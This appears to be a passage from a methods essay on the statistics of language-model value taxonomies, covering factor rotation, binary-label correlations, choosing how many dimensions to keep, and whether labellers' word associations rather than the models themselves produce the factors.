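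De Raad and colleagues published a reply the same year, which Ye and colleagues cite in support of their objections to theory-first systems. Those objections are reasons to take the words from a dictionary or a corpus. They don't bear on how to analyze the ratings, since a researcher can run a common factor analysis as easily as a PCA on a lexical list.

The choice of factor model for language model data should depend on what the researcher wants to claim. PCA is enough to summarize a long value profile in a few numbers that preserve as much of it as possible. A researcher needs common factors to claim that a language model has an underlying disposition that shows in several values and that the labels measure with error. Contreras estimated common factors by minimum residuals, a method that seeks the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between different items, ignoring the diagonal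 of the correlation matrix.

### Turning the axes

Neither method fixes the direction of the axes by itself. If $\mathbf{T}$ is any rotation matrix, then $\mathbf{T}\mathbf{T}^{T} = \mathbf{I}$, and for uncorrelated factors

$$(\mathbf{\Lambda}\mathbf{T})(\mathbf{\Lambda}\mathbf{T})^{T} = \mathbf{\Lambda}\mathbf{\Lambda}^{T}.$$

The rotated loadings reproduce the correlations exactly as well as the original loadings do. In the example, rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the first row of the table into the second.

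From the unrotated loadings, an analyst might report that some replies express more of everything, and that replies also differ in whether they are warm or rigorous. From the rotated loadings, the analyst would report two nearly separate qualities, warmth and rigor. All four words correlate positively, and the apparent trade-off in the unrotated loadings arises only because the second component has to be uncorrelated with the first. A two-ended axis from an unrotated analysis is therefore not evidence that its ends conflict.

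Unrotated components are useful because no other set of the same size retains more variance. But their direction depends on the list of words. Adding three more words for warmth would pull the largest component towards warmth, even if the models didn't change.

Analysts usually rotate the factors towards simple structure, in which each descriptor has one large loading and the others are near zero. Varimax does this while keeping the factors uncorrelated, whereas oblique methods such as oblimin allow them to correlate.

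An oblique rotation is the better starting point for value data. If the correlations across the two pairs were 0.4 instead of 0.1, uncorrelated common factors would have loadings of 0.72 and 0.28, which suggests that every word is a mixture of both factors. Correlated factors would have loadings of 0.775 and 0, with a correlation of 0.67 between them, so each word would load on only one factor and the overlap would appear in the correlation between factors. If the factors are nearly uncorrelated, little is lost, because the two kinds of rotation give almost the same loadings. Contreras used oblimin and found that Guardedness, a factor about refusing doubtful requests, correlated at no more than 0.09 in size with any of the other four. This is a finding because oblimin allows factors to correlate, whereas varimax would have forced those correlations to zero.

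An oblique solution gives both a loading and a correlation for each item on each factor. In the example with a factor correlation of 0.67, "rigor" has no direct tie to the warmth factor (a loading of 0) but still correlates with it at 0.52. Tables need to specify which of the two they report, because the same solution can look tidy or muddled depending on the choice.

### Labels of present and absent

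Both methods start from ordinary correlations. These cause trouble when a labeller only marks values as present or absent, because the correlation between two values then depends on how common each one is as well as on how closely they are related. Suppose each value has an underlying strength in a conversation, with a bell-shaped distribution, and the labeller marks it present once the strength passes a threshold. If the strengths of two values correlate at 0.6, the marks correlate at 0.41 when each value appears in half of the conversations, at 0.27 when each appears in 5%, and at only 0.20 when one appears in 5% and the other in 50%.

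The tetrachoric correlation uses the marks to estimate the correlation between the underlying strengths, and with enough data it would return 0.6 each time. It is unreliable for rare values. In 5,000 conversations, about the number that Anthropic had for each model and language, two unrelated values that each appear in 1% of conversations would occur together 0.5 times on average, and in about 61% of such samples they would never occur together. The estimated tetrachoric correlation would then be −1, unless the analyst adjusted the empty cell. Estimating the correlations pair by pair may also produce a table that no set of real scores could produce.

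An item response model avoids these pairwise estimates by modelling each mark directly. In a common version, the probability that value $j$ is present in conversation $i$ is

$$P(x_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_j\theta_i - b_j)}}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the conversation's position on the dimension, $a_j$ is how sharply the value's probability changes with that position, and $b_j$ governs how rare the value is. With $a_j = 2$ and $b_j = 3$, the value appears in 5% of conversations at the average position, 27% of those one standard deviation above it and 73% of those two above. A slope of 2 corresponds to a factor loading of about 0.76. Because rarity has its own parameter, it no longer makes the link between value and dimension look weaker, though estimates for rare values are still imprecise. With several dimensions, the model sums one term for each.

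Item response models also handle control variables more naturally. If an analyst subtracts the part of a present-or-absent column that the task and topic predict, the column no longer consists of ones and zeros, so the tetrachoric correlation doesn't apply. An item response model can instead include the task, topic and conversation length as further predictors in its equation.

The threshold assumption suits some values better than others. Warmth plausibly comes in degrees in almost any reply. "Patriotism" is absent from nearly every conversation because the subject never comes up, and it makes little sense to treat advice on a tax form as having a low level of it. For values like this, restricting the analysis to conversations where the value could come up would help more than using a different correlation. Graded scores like GPLA's need neither remedy, as long as they have many distinct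 levels.

### When every value rises together

Differences in response length or in readiness to agree raise all the correlations between descriptors. Training some models to present themselves as good assistants may have the same effect. The analysis then produces a general factor on which nearly every descriptor loads in the same direction.

Contreras found something close to this. The broadest of the five factors, Responsiveness, has 29 statements drawn from 11 of the 12 topics used to write the statements, and Contreras describes it as a "good assistant" factor. About half of the original statements were reversed, so that agreeing with them counted against the trait. A tendency to agree with every statement is therefore unlikely to explain the whole factor, and self-presentation is a better explanation. Models' Responsiveness scores correlated at 0.53 with ratings of their replies by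 other language models, but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. With 25 models, both figures are imprecise, and the difference between them only just reached statistical significance.

A large first component doesn't establish that a general factor exists. In the worked example every word loads at 0.67 on the largest component, and yet two factors with a correlation of 0.17 reproduce the whole table. Two other models do so as well:

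- A second-order model has a general factor that affects the words only through the two narrower factors. It loads on each of them at √0.17, or about 0.41.
- A bifactor model gives every word a direct loading of 0.32 on a general factor and 0.71 on a factor for its own pair. The correlation within a pair is then 0.32² + 0.71² = 0.6, and across pairs it is 0.32² = 0.1.

No statistic calculated from these four words can distinguish the three models. With more groups of words, the models make different predictions, but a bifactor model will often fit better simply because it has more free loadings. Outside information is more useful. If the general score of each reply closely follows its word count, the general factor probably reflects length. An analyst can also check how much the general factor contributes to a total score. In the bifactor version of the example, it accounts for 22% of the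 variance in the sum of the four scores, so that sum would be a poor measure of a general tendency.

Modelling a general factor is usually better than removing it by centring. A bifactor model keeps the general tendency in its own column, where the analyst can compare it with length or agreement and then look at the narrower factors separately.

### Circles, levels and networks

Rotation towards simple structure works badly if values form a circle. If Schwartz's ten values were evenly spaced and correlated according to the angle between them, the varimax score would be the same for every rotation of the two axes. The software would still print a rotated solution, but the boundaries between groups would be arbitrary.

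A circumplex model instead estimates an angle for each value and tests whether correlations fall steadily with distance around the circle. Ye and colleagues fitted one, developed by Michael Browne, to the correlations among their five factors. Social Responsibility and Rule-Following were close together, and Risk-Taking was opposite Rule-Following. They concluded that the system has a circular structure. The test is weak because five factors have only ten correlations among them, and Browne's unrestricted model has at least ten parameters: four angles, five for how much each factor shares with the rest, and one or more for how quickly correlations fall. The value-anchoring prompts could also have produced a circular pattern by themselves. Placing the individual values on the circle, using data collected without those prompts, would be much more informative.

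Multidimensional scaling makes fewer assumptions. It draws a map in which strongly correlated values lie close together. Its ordinal form uses only the rank order of the correlations, so a general tendency that raised them all by the same amount would leave the map unchanged, whereas it would produce a general factor in a factor analysis. The method is therefore good for checking whether the values form a circle. However, it doesn't score the models, and a flat map can mislead when the data have more than two dimensions. Schwartz suggested in 2017 that a sphere may describe values more accurately than a circle, in which case their order around the edge of the map depends partly on the angle of view. He also cited a 2016 study by Borg, Dobewall and Aavik that found his circle with an Estonian questionnaire based on the lexical approach, although a different method has given six correlated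 components for Estonian value words.

Hierarchical models suit a taxonomy with headings and subheadings. For example, a second-order factor model could be used to test whether the two subdimensions under each ValueLex heading correlate more with each other than with the other four. A simpler approach is to extract one component, then two, then three, and trace how the broad ones split. De Raad and colleagues did this with their European data. Schwartz argued that the result supported his circular model, which predicts that neighbouring values will group together, because components resembling self-direction, stimulation and achievement had all split off from the same broader one.

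Exploratory graph analysis groups descriptors without assuming hidden dimensions. It links two descriptors if they still correlate after controlling for all the others, sets the weakest links to zero, and looks for clusters of densely linked words. In the worked example, the correlation between "warmth" and "encouragement" is 0.59 with the other two words held constant, while the correlation between words from different pairs drops from 0.1 to 0.03, so the network splits into the same two pairs. A cluster is hard to distinguish statistically from a factor, because a common source would link all its descriptors to one another. The network is most useful for finding words that connect several clusters, as "transparency" might, because a factor table shows them only as moderate loadings on several factors.

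Networks need a lot of data. GPLA's 123 values have 7,503 possible links, too many to estimate from 33 language models. Anthropic's study has 339 values and 57,291 possible links, but it also has more than 300,000 conversations to estimate them from.

### The methods behind three systems

For GPLA, PCA was a reasonable way to shorten a list of graded scores, but it doesn't show that models have five underlying dispositions. Ye and colleagues then tested the result with confirmatory factor analysis, which, unlike PCA, assumes common factors. They also removed values to get clear loadings, and the published table contains 92 of the original 123, so some of its neatness comes from selection. They don't name a rotation, but their five factors correlate. Component scores from unrotated or varimax-rotated PCA are uncorrelated, so they must have used an oblique rotation or another kind of score,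 such as averages over each factor's values.

Published figures allow a further check on GPLA's two smallest factors, Rationality and Self-Competence. Cronbach's alpha for the four Rationality values is 0.722, which implies an average correlation of about 0.39 if their variances are similar. The products of their loadings, which estimate the correlation due to the factor itself, also average 0.39. For the six Self-Competence values, alpha implies an average correlation of about 0.35, but the products of the loadings average only 0.24. Other components must therefore account for about a third of the average correlation among the Self-Competence values, so there is weaker evidence that Self-Competence is a separate dimension.

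Biedma and colleagues chose exploratory factor analysis for ValueLex, which fits their aim of finding underlying dimensions. But their data were lists of words, in which each term is either present or absent, and they don't specify the extraction method, rotation or type of correlation in their description of the method. Without these details, readers can't rule out that some of the groups reflect how often models use a word.

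Anthropic's value axes are a sound summary of which values vary together in Claude's conversations, and the sample is large enough for the more demanding models described here. The article refers only to "dimensionality reduction" and leaves the details to an appendix. Longer conversations leave room for more values of every kind, which would tend to produce a general axis, but none of the four is general. The controls or some form of scaling may have removed it. The two-ended names imply that the ends are opposites, which the axes alone can't establish, especially for Depth and Brevity and for Candor and Execution, which The Decoder reports could appear in the same conversation. Anthropic could check each axis by counting the values from each end in every conversation and correlating the two counts, using the same controls. If the counts for Candor and Execution rise together, two separate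 scales would describe Claude better than one two-ended scale.

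## How many dimensions should be kept?

Replacing Candor vs. Execution with two separate scales would give Claude five dimensions instead of four, and the same data could supply many more. The analyst has to decide how many to keep, because keeping too few forces unrelated values together and keeping too many splits real factors and adds trivial ones. Statisticians have proposed several rules for choosing the number, but they often give different answers.

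### Large eigenvalues and bends in the curve

The simplest rule, the Kaiser criterion, is to keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because a component should account for at least as much variance as a single descriptor. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* (Cosemans, Rosseel and Gelper, 2021) cites a review in which 55% of studies used this rule. However, even unrelated descriptors correlate slightly in a finite sample, so some components will have eigenvalues above 1 by chance. If GPLA's 123 values were all unrelated and its 693 rows were independent, about 56 components would still pass.

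The scree plot shows the eigenvalues in descending order. The curve usually falls steeply and then levels off, and the analyst keeps the components before the bend. In the same review, 46% of studies used this method. But some curves have no clear bend, and others have several.

In a simulation, the true number of factors is known, so researchers can check the rules against it. *On the Relevance of Assumptions Associated with Classical Factor Analytic Approaches* simulated data sets with four factors and 200 respondents. With PCA, the Kaiser criterion gave too many dimensions. The scree plot gave four in most cases, but its estimates varied widely across data sets. A third method, parallel analysis, varied less and estimated the true number very well.

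### Comparing the data with noise

Parallel analysis replaces the fixed cut-off of 1 with the eigenvalues that chance alone would produce.

1. Calculate the eigenvalues of the real correlation matrix and put them in descending order.
2. Generate at least 100 random data sets with the same numbers of rows and columns, either by drawing random numbers or by shuffling each column of the real data separately.
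3. Calculate the eigenvalues of each random data set, and find the average or the 95th percentile of the largest, the second largest, and so on.
4. Keep components for as long as each real eigenvalue is larger than the random one of the same rank.

The 95th percentile is stricter than the average, so it reduces the chance of keeping too many dimensions. But *Risky Business*, which examines factor analysis of survey data, cites a comparison that found no clear support for preferring it. A revised version of parallel analysis changes the random data at each step. To test for a third factor, for example, it compares the real data with simulated data that contain two factors.

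For large tables of pure noise, a formula gives the approximate size of the largest eigenvalue. With $p$ descriptors and $N$ independent rows, it is

$$\lambda_{\max} \approx \left(1+\sqrt{p/N}\right)^2.$$

This follows from the Marchenko–Pastur law, a result about large random matrices. *Stochastic Approximation EM for Exploratory Item Factor Analysis* (2019) describes an "empirical Kaiser criterion" that uses the same law to set its cut-offs. The formula gives thresholds that differ greatly across the published studies.

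| Data | Rows | Descriptors | Largest noise eigenvalue, if rows are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPLA | 693 | 123 | 2.0 |
| ValueLex, main study | 525 | 197 | 2.6 |
| ValueLex, pretrained models | 183 | 564 | 7.6 |
| Anthropic's value axes | 309,815 | 339 | 1.07 |

With very large samples, parallel analysis instead keeps too many factors, because the noise threshold is so close to 1 that even tiny patterns exceed it. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) applied several rules to one large set of measurements of computer code. Parallel analysis suggested 21 factors, the Kaiser criterion 5, the scree plot between 2 and 7, and theory 6. The analysis tentatively kept 7. Many of the 21 may have been real patterns too small to be worth naming, and a test against noise can't determine how large a pattern must be to matter.

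The number of factors is also harder to choose when the labels are only present or absent. *A systematic approach to identify and evaluate missing data patterns and mechanisms* (2020) cites a simulation by Finch in which parallel analysis was less effective for items with only two possible answers. Cosemans, Rosseel and Gelper also simulated such data and found that ordinary correlations worked better than tetrachoric ones for choosing the number of factors. An analyst can therefore use ordinary correlations to choose the number of factors and a model designed for binary data to estimate the loadings. In their simulations, exploratory graph analysis was more accurate than the traditional rules in most conditions.

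### When the rows come in groups

The threshold of 2.0 for GPLA assumes 693 independent rows. If the rows carry only as much information as about 63 independent ones, as they would if half of each score's variance lay between models, the formula gives a threshold of about 5.7. This substitution is rough, and a calculation that treats the noise between and within models separately gives about 5.0. Either way, more than a dozen eigenvalues would exceed 2.0 even if no two values were related, and a parallel analysis that shuffled the rows as if they were independent would keep those meaningless dimensions.

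A better version preserves the grouping of scores by model and prompt. GPLA's scores for each value form a table with 33 rows, one per model, and 21 columns, one per prompt. The analyst shuffles whole rows and whole columns, separately for each value. This removes the links between values, but scores from the same model still resemble one another, as do scores under the same prompt. The eigenvalues from many such shuffles provide the thresholds. If the analyst shuffles only the rows, the comparison data also keep the correlations between values that the value-anchoring prompts create, so a dimension is kept only if its eigenvalue exceeds what the prompts alone would produce.

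Ye and colleagues plot their eigenvalues without listing them, but the published loadings roughly indicate each dimension's size. The squared loadings of the values listed under each factor add up to 20.6 for Social Responsibility, 9.5 for Risk-Taking, 5.1 for Rule-Following, 1.6 for Rationality and 1.5 for Self-Competence. These sums are too low because the table omits each factor's loadings on values listed under the other factors. Even so, the first two dimensions are well above the noise threshold, and Rule-Following probably is too, since the threshold is lower for the third factor than for the first. Rationality and Self-Competence would exceed their thresholds only if their unpublished loadings were fairly large.

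### Leftover correlations and hidden scores

In Velicer's minimum average partial test (MAP), the analyst removes the first component from the descriptors, calculates the correlations among what remains, and averages their squares. The analyst repeats this with the first two components removed, then the first three, and so on, and keeps the number that gives the lowest average. Suppose ten descriptors form two groups of five, with correlations of 0.6 within each group and 0.3 between the groups. The average square is 0.21 before any components are removed, 0.10 after removing one, 0.03 after two, and at least 0.05 after three, so MAP gives two dimensions.

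The test can miss small factors. In the earlier example, words correlate at 0.6 within each pair ("warmth" with "encouragement", "rigor" with "accuracy") and at 0.1 across pairs. Removing the first component raises the average squared correlation from 0.13 to 0.29, so under Velicer's rule the analyst keeps no components. The British Psychological Society's *Finding the magic number* notes that MAP tends to underestimate the number of factors, though it may be more accurate than the Kaiser criterion or the scree plot. For GPLA, the test would be most likely to miss a factor like Rationality, which has only four values.

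The analyst can also choose the number of dimensions that best predicts held-out data. With PCA, the analyst should hide some descriptors in the held-out rows, estimate each row's position on the components from the other descriptors, and predict the hidden scores. Components that only fit noise then make the predictions worse. If the analyst instead used every score in a row to find its position, each extra component would reproduce the row more closely, so the test would always select the largest number. For GPLA, the analyst should hold out all 21 rows from each test model. Otherwise, the remaining data would contain near-copies of the held-out rows.

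### How the published studies chose

Biedma and colleagues say they used eigenvalues to choose the number of dimensions in ValueLex, but their description of the method gives neither the eigenvalues nor a cut-off. They can hardly have kept every component with an eigenvalue above 1, since pure noise with 197 terms and 525 rows would yield more than 80 such components. That rule would be even less useful for their pretrained models. Data from 183 respondents can have at most 182 components with any variance, so if all 564 words went into the analysis, the average eigenvalue of those components would be at least 3.1. It is therefore unclear whether the pretrained models really have one more dimension than the others.

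Ye and colleagues found a bend in GPLA's scree plot at the fifth or sixth component and kept five because of their high reliability, as measured by Cronbach's alpha. For $k$ standardised values with an average correlation of $\bar{r}$,

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar{r}}{1+(k-1)\,\bar{r}}.$$

Alpha rises with both the number of values and their correlations. With four values, alpha reaches the usual minimum of 0.7 when the average correlation is 0.37, but with 43 values an average of 0.05 is enough. Social Responsibility has 43 values and an alpha of 0.957, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.34.

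A high alpha over so many values doesn't show that they measure one thing. Suppose 44 values form two groups of 22, with correlations of 0.6 within each group and none between them. Alpha for the whole set is 0.95, even though it contains two unrelated dimensions. Social Responsibility could likewise combine concern for others with, say, concern for fair institutions, and have much the same alpha.

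Alpha is therefore a poor way to choose between five factors and six. It measures how reliable a score is once the analyst has chosen its values. All five factors passed 0.7 only after Ye and colleagues had removed some values, and a real sixth factor with only three or four values could have fallen below 0.7.

Finch recommended fitting confirmatory models with different numbers of factors and comparing their root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), a measure of misfit for which 0.08 is a common upper limit. Ye and colleagues report an RMSEA of 0.12 for their five factors. This may mean five factors are too few, but the misfit could also arise because a confirmatory model usually ties each value to a single factor.

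Anthropic's article doesn't explain why there are four value axes. If the researchers standardised the columns, the four axes have an average eigenvalue of almost 13 (15% of 339, divided by four), compared with a noise threshold of 1.07, so chance is not a concern. Many smaller dimensions would probably pass that threshold too. The researchers probably kept four because those were the patterns they found large and clear enough to describe.

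### What 15% of the variation means

The axes explain 15% of the variation left after the controls, but this is an average over values that they explain very unequally. For example, the overall figure would be 15% if the axes explained 50% of the variance in 60 values and 7.5% in the other 279. The axes could therefore describe warmth or caution well but describe most of the list very poorly.

Errors in the labels lower the share of variance that the axes explain. Suppose a value is present in 5% of conversations, and the labeller misses it in 20% of those and wrongly marks it in 1% of the others. The value's true presence then accounts for 63% of the variance in the labels. For a value present in 1% of conversations, the same error rates reduce this to 35%. If the errors were random, no set of axes could explain the rest.

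Using yes-or-no labels for values that are expressed to varying degrees lowers the figure further. Suppose one dimension accounts for 60% of the variance in how strongly Claude expresses each of a group of values, and each value is strong enough to count as present in 5% of conversations. The dimension would then account for about 27% of the variance in perfect yes-or-no labels, and about 17% in labels with the error rates above. So a figure of 15% is compatible with dimensions that matter a great deal.

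But it doesn't prove that they do, because errors can also raise the figure. If a labeller tends to mark "warmth" whenever it has marked "positivity", its mistakes will look like a shared dimension. Anthropic could get a better benchmark by having a different model label some of the same conversations. If the two sets of labels shared only 40% of their variance, for instance, 15% would be a substantial part of what any axes could explain.

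### One dimension, then two, then three

Different numbers of dimensions can correctly describe the same data at different levels of detail. Suppose twelve descriptors form three groups of four, for warmth, respect and rigor. Descriptors correlate at 0.6 within a group, at 0.4 between warmth and respect, and at 0.1 between rigor and either of the other groups. The eigenvalues are 4.6, 2.6 and 1.2, followed by nine of 0.4. With 100 independent rows, parallel analysis would usually keep two dimensions, because chance often produces a third eigenvalue larger than 1.2. With 3,000 rows, it would keep three. The two-dimension summary is still accurate, but it combines warmth and respect, which only the larger sample can reliably separate.

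To show the hierarchy, the analyst extracts one component, then two, then three, and rotates each solution after the first. In this example, the single component combines all twelve descriptors, though rigor contributes least. With two components, one covers warmth and respect and the other covers rigor. With three, warmth and respect separate. The analyst then correlates the respondents' scores at each level with their scores at the next. Between the second and third levels, the rigor component would correlate at nearly 1 with its successor, which shows that it has barely changed. The warmth-and-respect component would correlate at about 0.7 with each of the two components that replace it.

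The analyst can stop adding components when a new one consists of only one or two descriptors, or when it does not appear in data set aside for checking. Publishing every level up to that point lets readers choose how much detail they want. A company comparing two chatbots may want three broad scores, while a researcher studying the effects of training may need ten.

Keeping three, four or five dimensions could be defensible in this way, but ValueLex, the value axes and GPLA come from different data, so they aren't three levels of one hierarchy. Ye and colleagues could extract three and four components from their existing scores and see whether Self-Competence merges with Risk-Taking or disappears. The three-component solution would be the better starting point for comparing GPLA with ValueLex's three broad dimensions.

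## Do the factors describe the models or only the meanings of the words?

The factors depend on a labeller's decisions about which values each reply shows. A labeller who marks "warmth" in a reply may also mark "kindness" without separate evidence, because warm replies are usually kind. If this happens often, the resulting factor describes how the labeller associates the two words rather than the model that wrote the replies.

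A labeller can create a correlation between two values even if it only sometimes marks one because it sees the other. Suppose warmth and kindness each occur in 5% of conversations, independently of each other. The labeller finds every real case of both, but when it sees warmth without kindness, it also marks kindness 30% of the time. The two labels then correlate at 0.25. Controlling for the task, the topic and the user's values, as Anthropic did for its value axes, would not remove this correlation, because it arises when the labeller reads the reply. Merging near-synonyms helps, but a labeller can also associate words that differ in meaning, such as "warmth" and "encouragement".

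### Evidence from questionnaires

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in surveys of people. Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Survey Responses*, used language-processing algorithms to measure the similarity in meaning between questions in established surveys of leadership, work motivation and work outcomes. These similarities explained 60% to 86% of the variance in people's response patterns.

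According to what these researchers call the semantic theory of survey response, the meanings of the questions largely determine how the answers correlate. *Culture Blind Leadership Research*, which builds on this work, stresses that the theory concerns how questions relate to each other, not how high the scores are. For example, wording might predict that employees who trust their manager also admire their manager, but not how many employees do. Wording therefore predicts the correlations, which are the data that factor analysis uses.

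Other studies report effects of different sizes. *semanticfa* (2026), which presents software for factor-analysing a questionnaire without any answers, describes a model that predicts correlations from wording. After adjustment for sampling error, its predictions correlated with the observed correlations at 0.59 for single questions and 0.84 for whole scales, explaining 35% and 71% of the variance. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) cites an experiment by Lehtonen and colleagues, who generated synthetic answers to a questionnaire about automated vehicles by repeatedly choosing the response whose embedding was closest to an earlier one. The synthetic data accounted for 40% of the correlations between variables in human answers.

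These figures have two possible explanations. *Evaluating cross-encoders for semantic similarity assessment in psychological questionnaires* (2026) raises the more worrying one, that similar questions may draw similar answers even when the qualities they measure don't overlap. The other is that word meanings reflect real patterns in people. If kind people are often warm, writers will use the two words together, and an embedding model will place them close to each other. Its predictions would then succeed because the two traits do tend to occur together.

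Shared vocabulary can also create apparent structure. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) compared the texts of questions without using any answers. Similarity in vocabulary alone reproduced 82.9% of the contrast between questions meant for the same factor and questions meant for different ones. When paraphrases replaced the original questions, six of the intended factors kept more than 80% of their contrast, but one kept only 23.9%. Researchers could also paraphrase value descriptors, for example by replacing "responsible guidance" with "steering people away from danger", and check whether the new wording still groups with "responsibility".

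In a survey, the respondent reads the questions. In Anthropic's study, the Claude model talking to the user never saw the list of 339 values. The labeller saw it and in effect filled in a 339-item questionnaire about each conversation, so the semantic theory applies to the labeller. When models rate themselves, as they did for Contreras, the model being rated also reads the items.

### Removing what meaning predicts

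An analyst can measure how much of a value taxonomy the word meanings explain. For every pair of descriptors $i$ and $j$, the analyst takes the similarity of their embeddings, $s_{ij}$, and their correlation in the data, $r_{ij}$, and fits a line:

$$r_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s_{ij} + e_{ij}.$$

The remainder $e_{ij}$ is the part of the correlation that similarity doesn't predict. The figures for these four values are invented.

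| Pair | Similarity | Observed correlation | Predicted | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warmth, kindness | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.63 | −0.13 |
| warmth, humor | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| kindness, humor | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| warmth, rigor | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.03 | −0.17 |
| kindness, rigor | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| humor, rigor | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.16 | −0.14 |

Similarity in meaning explains 66% of the variation among these correlations. The highest correlation, between "warmth" and "kindness", is no higher than expected from the words' meanings. But "humor" correlates with both much more strongly than expected from its meaning, so those correlations are better evidence about the replies.

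With a full list of values, the analyst can run a factor analysis on the remainders. Subtraction may leave a table that no real scores could produce, however, so it is safer to include similarity in the factor model itself:

$$\mathbf{R} = \mathbf{\Lambda}\mathbf{\Phi}\mathbf{\Lambda}^{T} + \gamma\,\mathbf{S} + \mathbf{\Psi}.$$

$\mathbf{S}$ is the table of similarities, and $\gamma \ge 0$ is its weight, estimated from the data. If a factor keeps its loadings after the analyst adds this term, similarity of meaning doesn't explain the factor.

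The analyst can also extract factors directly from the similarity table and compare them with the observed ones. The most informative values are those that the two solutions assign to different factors. In GPLA, for example, "accuracy" loads at 0.485 on Social Responsibility, but a grouping by meaning would probably put it under Rationality with "logic" and "evidence-based". Ye and colleagues don't report such a comparison, but they published loadings for 92 values, which would be enough to make one.

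Embeddings only roughly approximate the labeller's understanding of value words. They can place "stability" and "change" close together, although the labeller would usually treat praise for stability as evidence against valuing change. Researchers could get a better baseline by showing the labeller pairs of value words without any conversation, asking how likely a reply that expresses one is to express the other, and using its answers in place of $\mathbf{S}$.

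The objection fails if word meanings predict the correlations poorly, but the result is ambiguous if they predict them well, because the labeller's expectations may be correct. Comparing groups of models helps, because the word meanings stay the same. Suppose one labeller reads conversations from two companies' models, and warmth goes with less rigor in one company's models and more rigor in the other's. Word meanings can't easily explain that difference. They could, however, produce identical factors in every model, so finding identical factors is weaker evidence than it seems that the factors describe the models. *Culture Blind Leadership Research* raises a similar problem with surveys of people, which may fail to detect cultural differences if their correlations come from word meanings.

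### Testing the labeller

The Decoder reports only two checks on Claude Sonnet 4.6's labels for the value axes, a manual review and a test using 800 conversations translated into eight languages. The translations can show whether the labels change when only the language does, but not whether Sonnet 4.6 marks "positivity" merely because it has marked "warmth", since it could do that in every language.

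A labeller from another company would be a better check, but researchers have to compare ratings of individual conversations, because factor analysis depends on them. *Value Faces* (2026) had 12 models rate how strongly people expressed each of Schwartz's ten values in 245 conversations. The models largely agreed on the average ordering of the values, with a mean rank correlation of 0.81, but their ratings of single conversations differed by an average of 0.84 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Random ratings spread evenly over the scale would differ by 1.6.

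Labellers from different companies can also interpret the same text differently. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, had Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. The three judges agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42. Judging whether an answer complies with a long set of rules is different from judging whether it expresses warmth, so agreement on value labels could be higher or lower.

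With two labellers, the analyst can correlate one labeller's marks for "warmth" with the other's marks for "kindness". In the example at the start of this section, the correlation would fall from 0.25 to zero if the second labeller didn't habitually infer kindness from warmth, but would stay at 0.25 if both labellers did. Models from different companies learn from much of the same human writing, so they probably share many such associations.

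Labelling each value in a separate call tests for a different error. When a model marks a long list in one pass, its earlier marks become part of its input and may influence the later ones. Anthropic's article doesn't specify whether Claude judged the 339 values together or one at a time. Labelling the whole sample separately would take about 105 million calls, but testing 20 values from the ends of the axes on 1,000 conversations would take 20,000. If a correlation disappeared in this test, it would have come from labelling the values together.

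GPLA's evaluator already judges each statement against one value at a time, yet it still detects values very readily. Ye and colleagues tested their list on 512 real conversations chosen as likely to involve values, and detected an average of 47.6 of the 123 values per conversation. Huang and colleagues, whose labeller named values freely instead of checking a list, found about four per conversation. Ye and colleagues present their result as evidence that the list covers what people and models talk about. But if a single sentence about sharing work fairly counts towards "equity", "teamwork", "unity" and "respect", the scores for those values will correlate whatever else the respondent writes. This could account for part of the large Social Responsibility factor.

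People also know which words have similar meanings, so human labels help only if researchers collect them carefully. Reviewers who approve a list of labels see both "warmth" and "kindness" on it, and their judgment of one can influence their judgment of the other. It would be better to have each reader look for a single value in unlabelled conversations, with different readers for different values. A reader's mark for one value then couldn't influence the mark for another, although readers would still share associations between the values.

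Researchers could measure the labeller's habits most directly by editing the replies. They could add a friendly greeting and a joke to several hundred replies, without adding any encouragement, and count how often the labeller marks "encouragement" where it hadn't before. Anthropic could also run an easier check with data it already has, because its tool wrote a short description of how Claude had expressed each value it labelled. If the descriptions for "warmth" and "positivity" usually refer to the same sentence, the axis is counting one piece of behaviour twice.

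### Predicting which model is safer

A taxonomy that predicts something other than its own labels has better support. To test this for GPLA, Ye and colleagues gave models the prompts from SALAD-Bench, a published safety test, and measured the values in their answers. They then trained a classifier to predict which of two models had the higher safety score. Each model gets a single number, $s$, which is a weighted sum of its value scores, and the predicted probability that model $i$ is safer than model $j$ is

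$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}.$$

The classifier was right 87% of the time with GPLA's five factors, 81% with Schwartz's four broad values and 74% with his ten narrower ones, where guessing would give 50%. The reported spreads are 9, 15 and 16 percentage points, all larger than the 6-point lead over the four broad values. The ten values are also at a disadvantage, because a classifier with more weights to learn is more likely to fit chance patterns in a small sample.

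The values unsurprisingly predicted safety, because both measurements involve answers to safety prompts. A model that refuses to help with a burglary will get a high safety score on the benchmark and a law-abiding rating from the value evaluator. A stricter test would measure values in ordinary advice and use them to predict safety on separate prompts.

The classifier gives Social Responsibility, Rule-Following and Rationality weights between 0.77 and 0.81, but gives Risk-Taking −0.74 and Self-Competence −0.89. If the factor scores are on similar scales, it comes close to adding the first three scores and subtracting the other two, so a single scale running from reckless to responsible might work as well. Ye and colleagues also didn't compare their factors with five groups made from word meanings alone, which would have shown whether the correlations in the data added anything.

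### Grouping values by what training does to them

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how training a model on one value changes its behaviour on others. They started with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. They trained four openly available models on 49 of these values, one value at a time, using two training methods. They tested every trained model on scenarios in which two values support different actions.

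If $a$ is a model's score for following a value before training and $a'$ its score afterwards, the effect of the training is

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a,\\[2mm] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a. \end{cases}$$

A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 closes a quarter of the remaining gap and gives 0.25. A fall from 0.60 to 0.45 gives −0.25.

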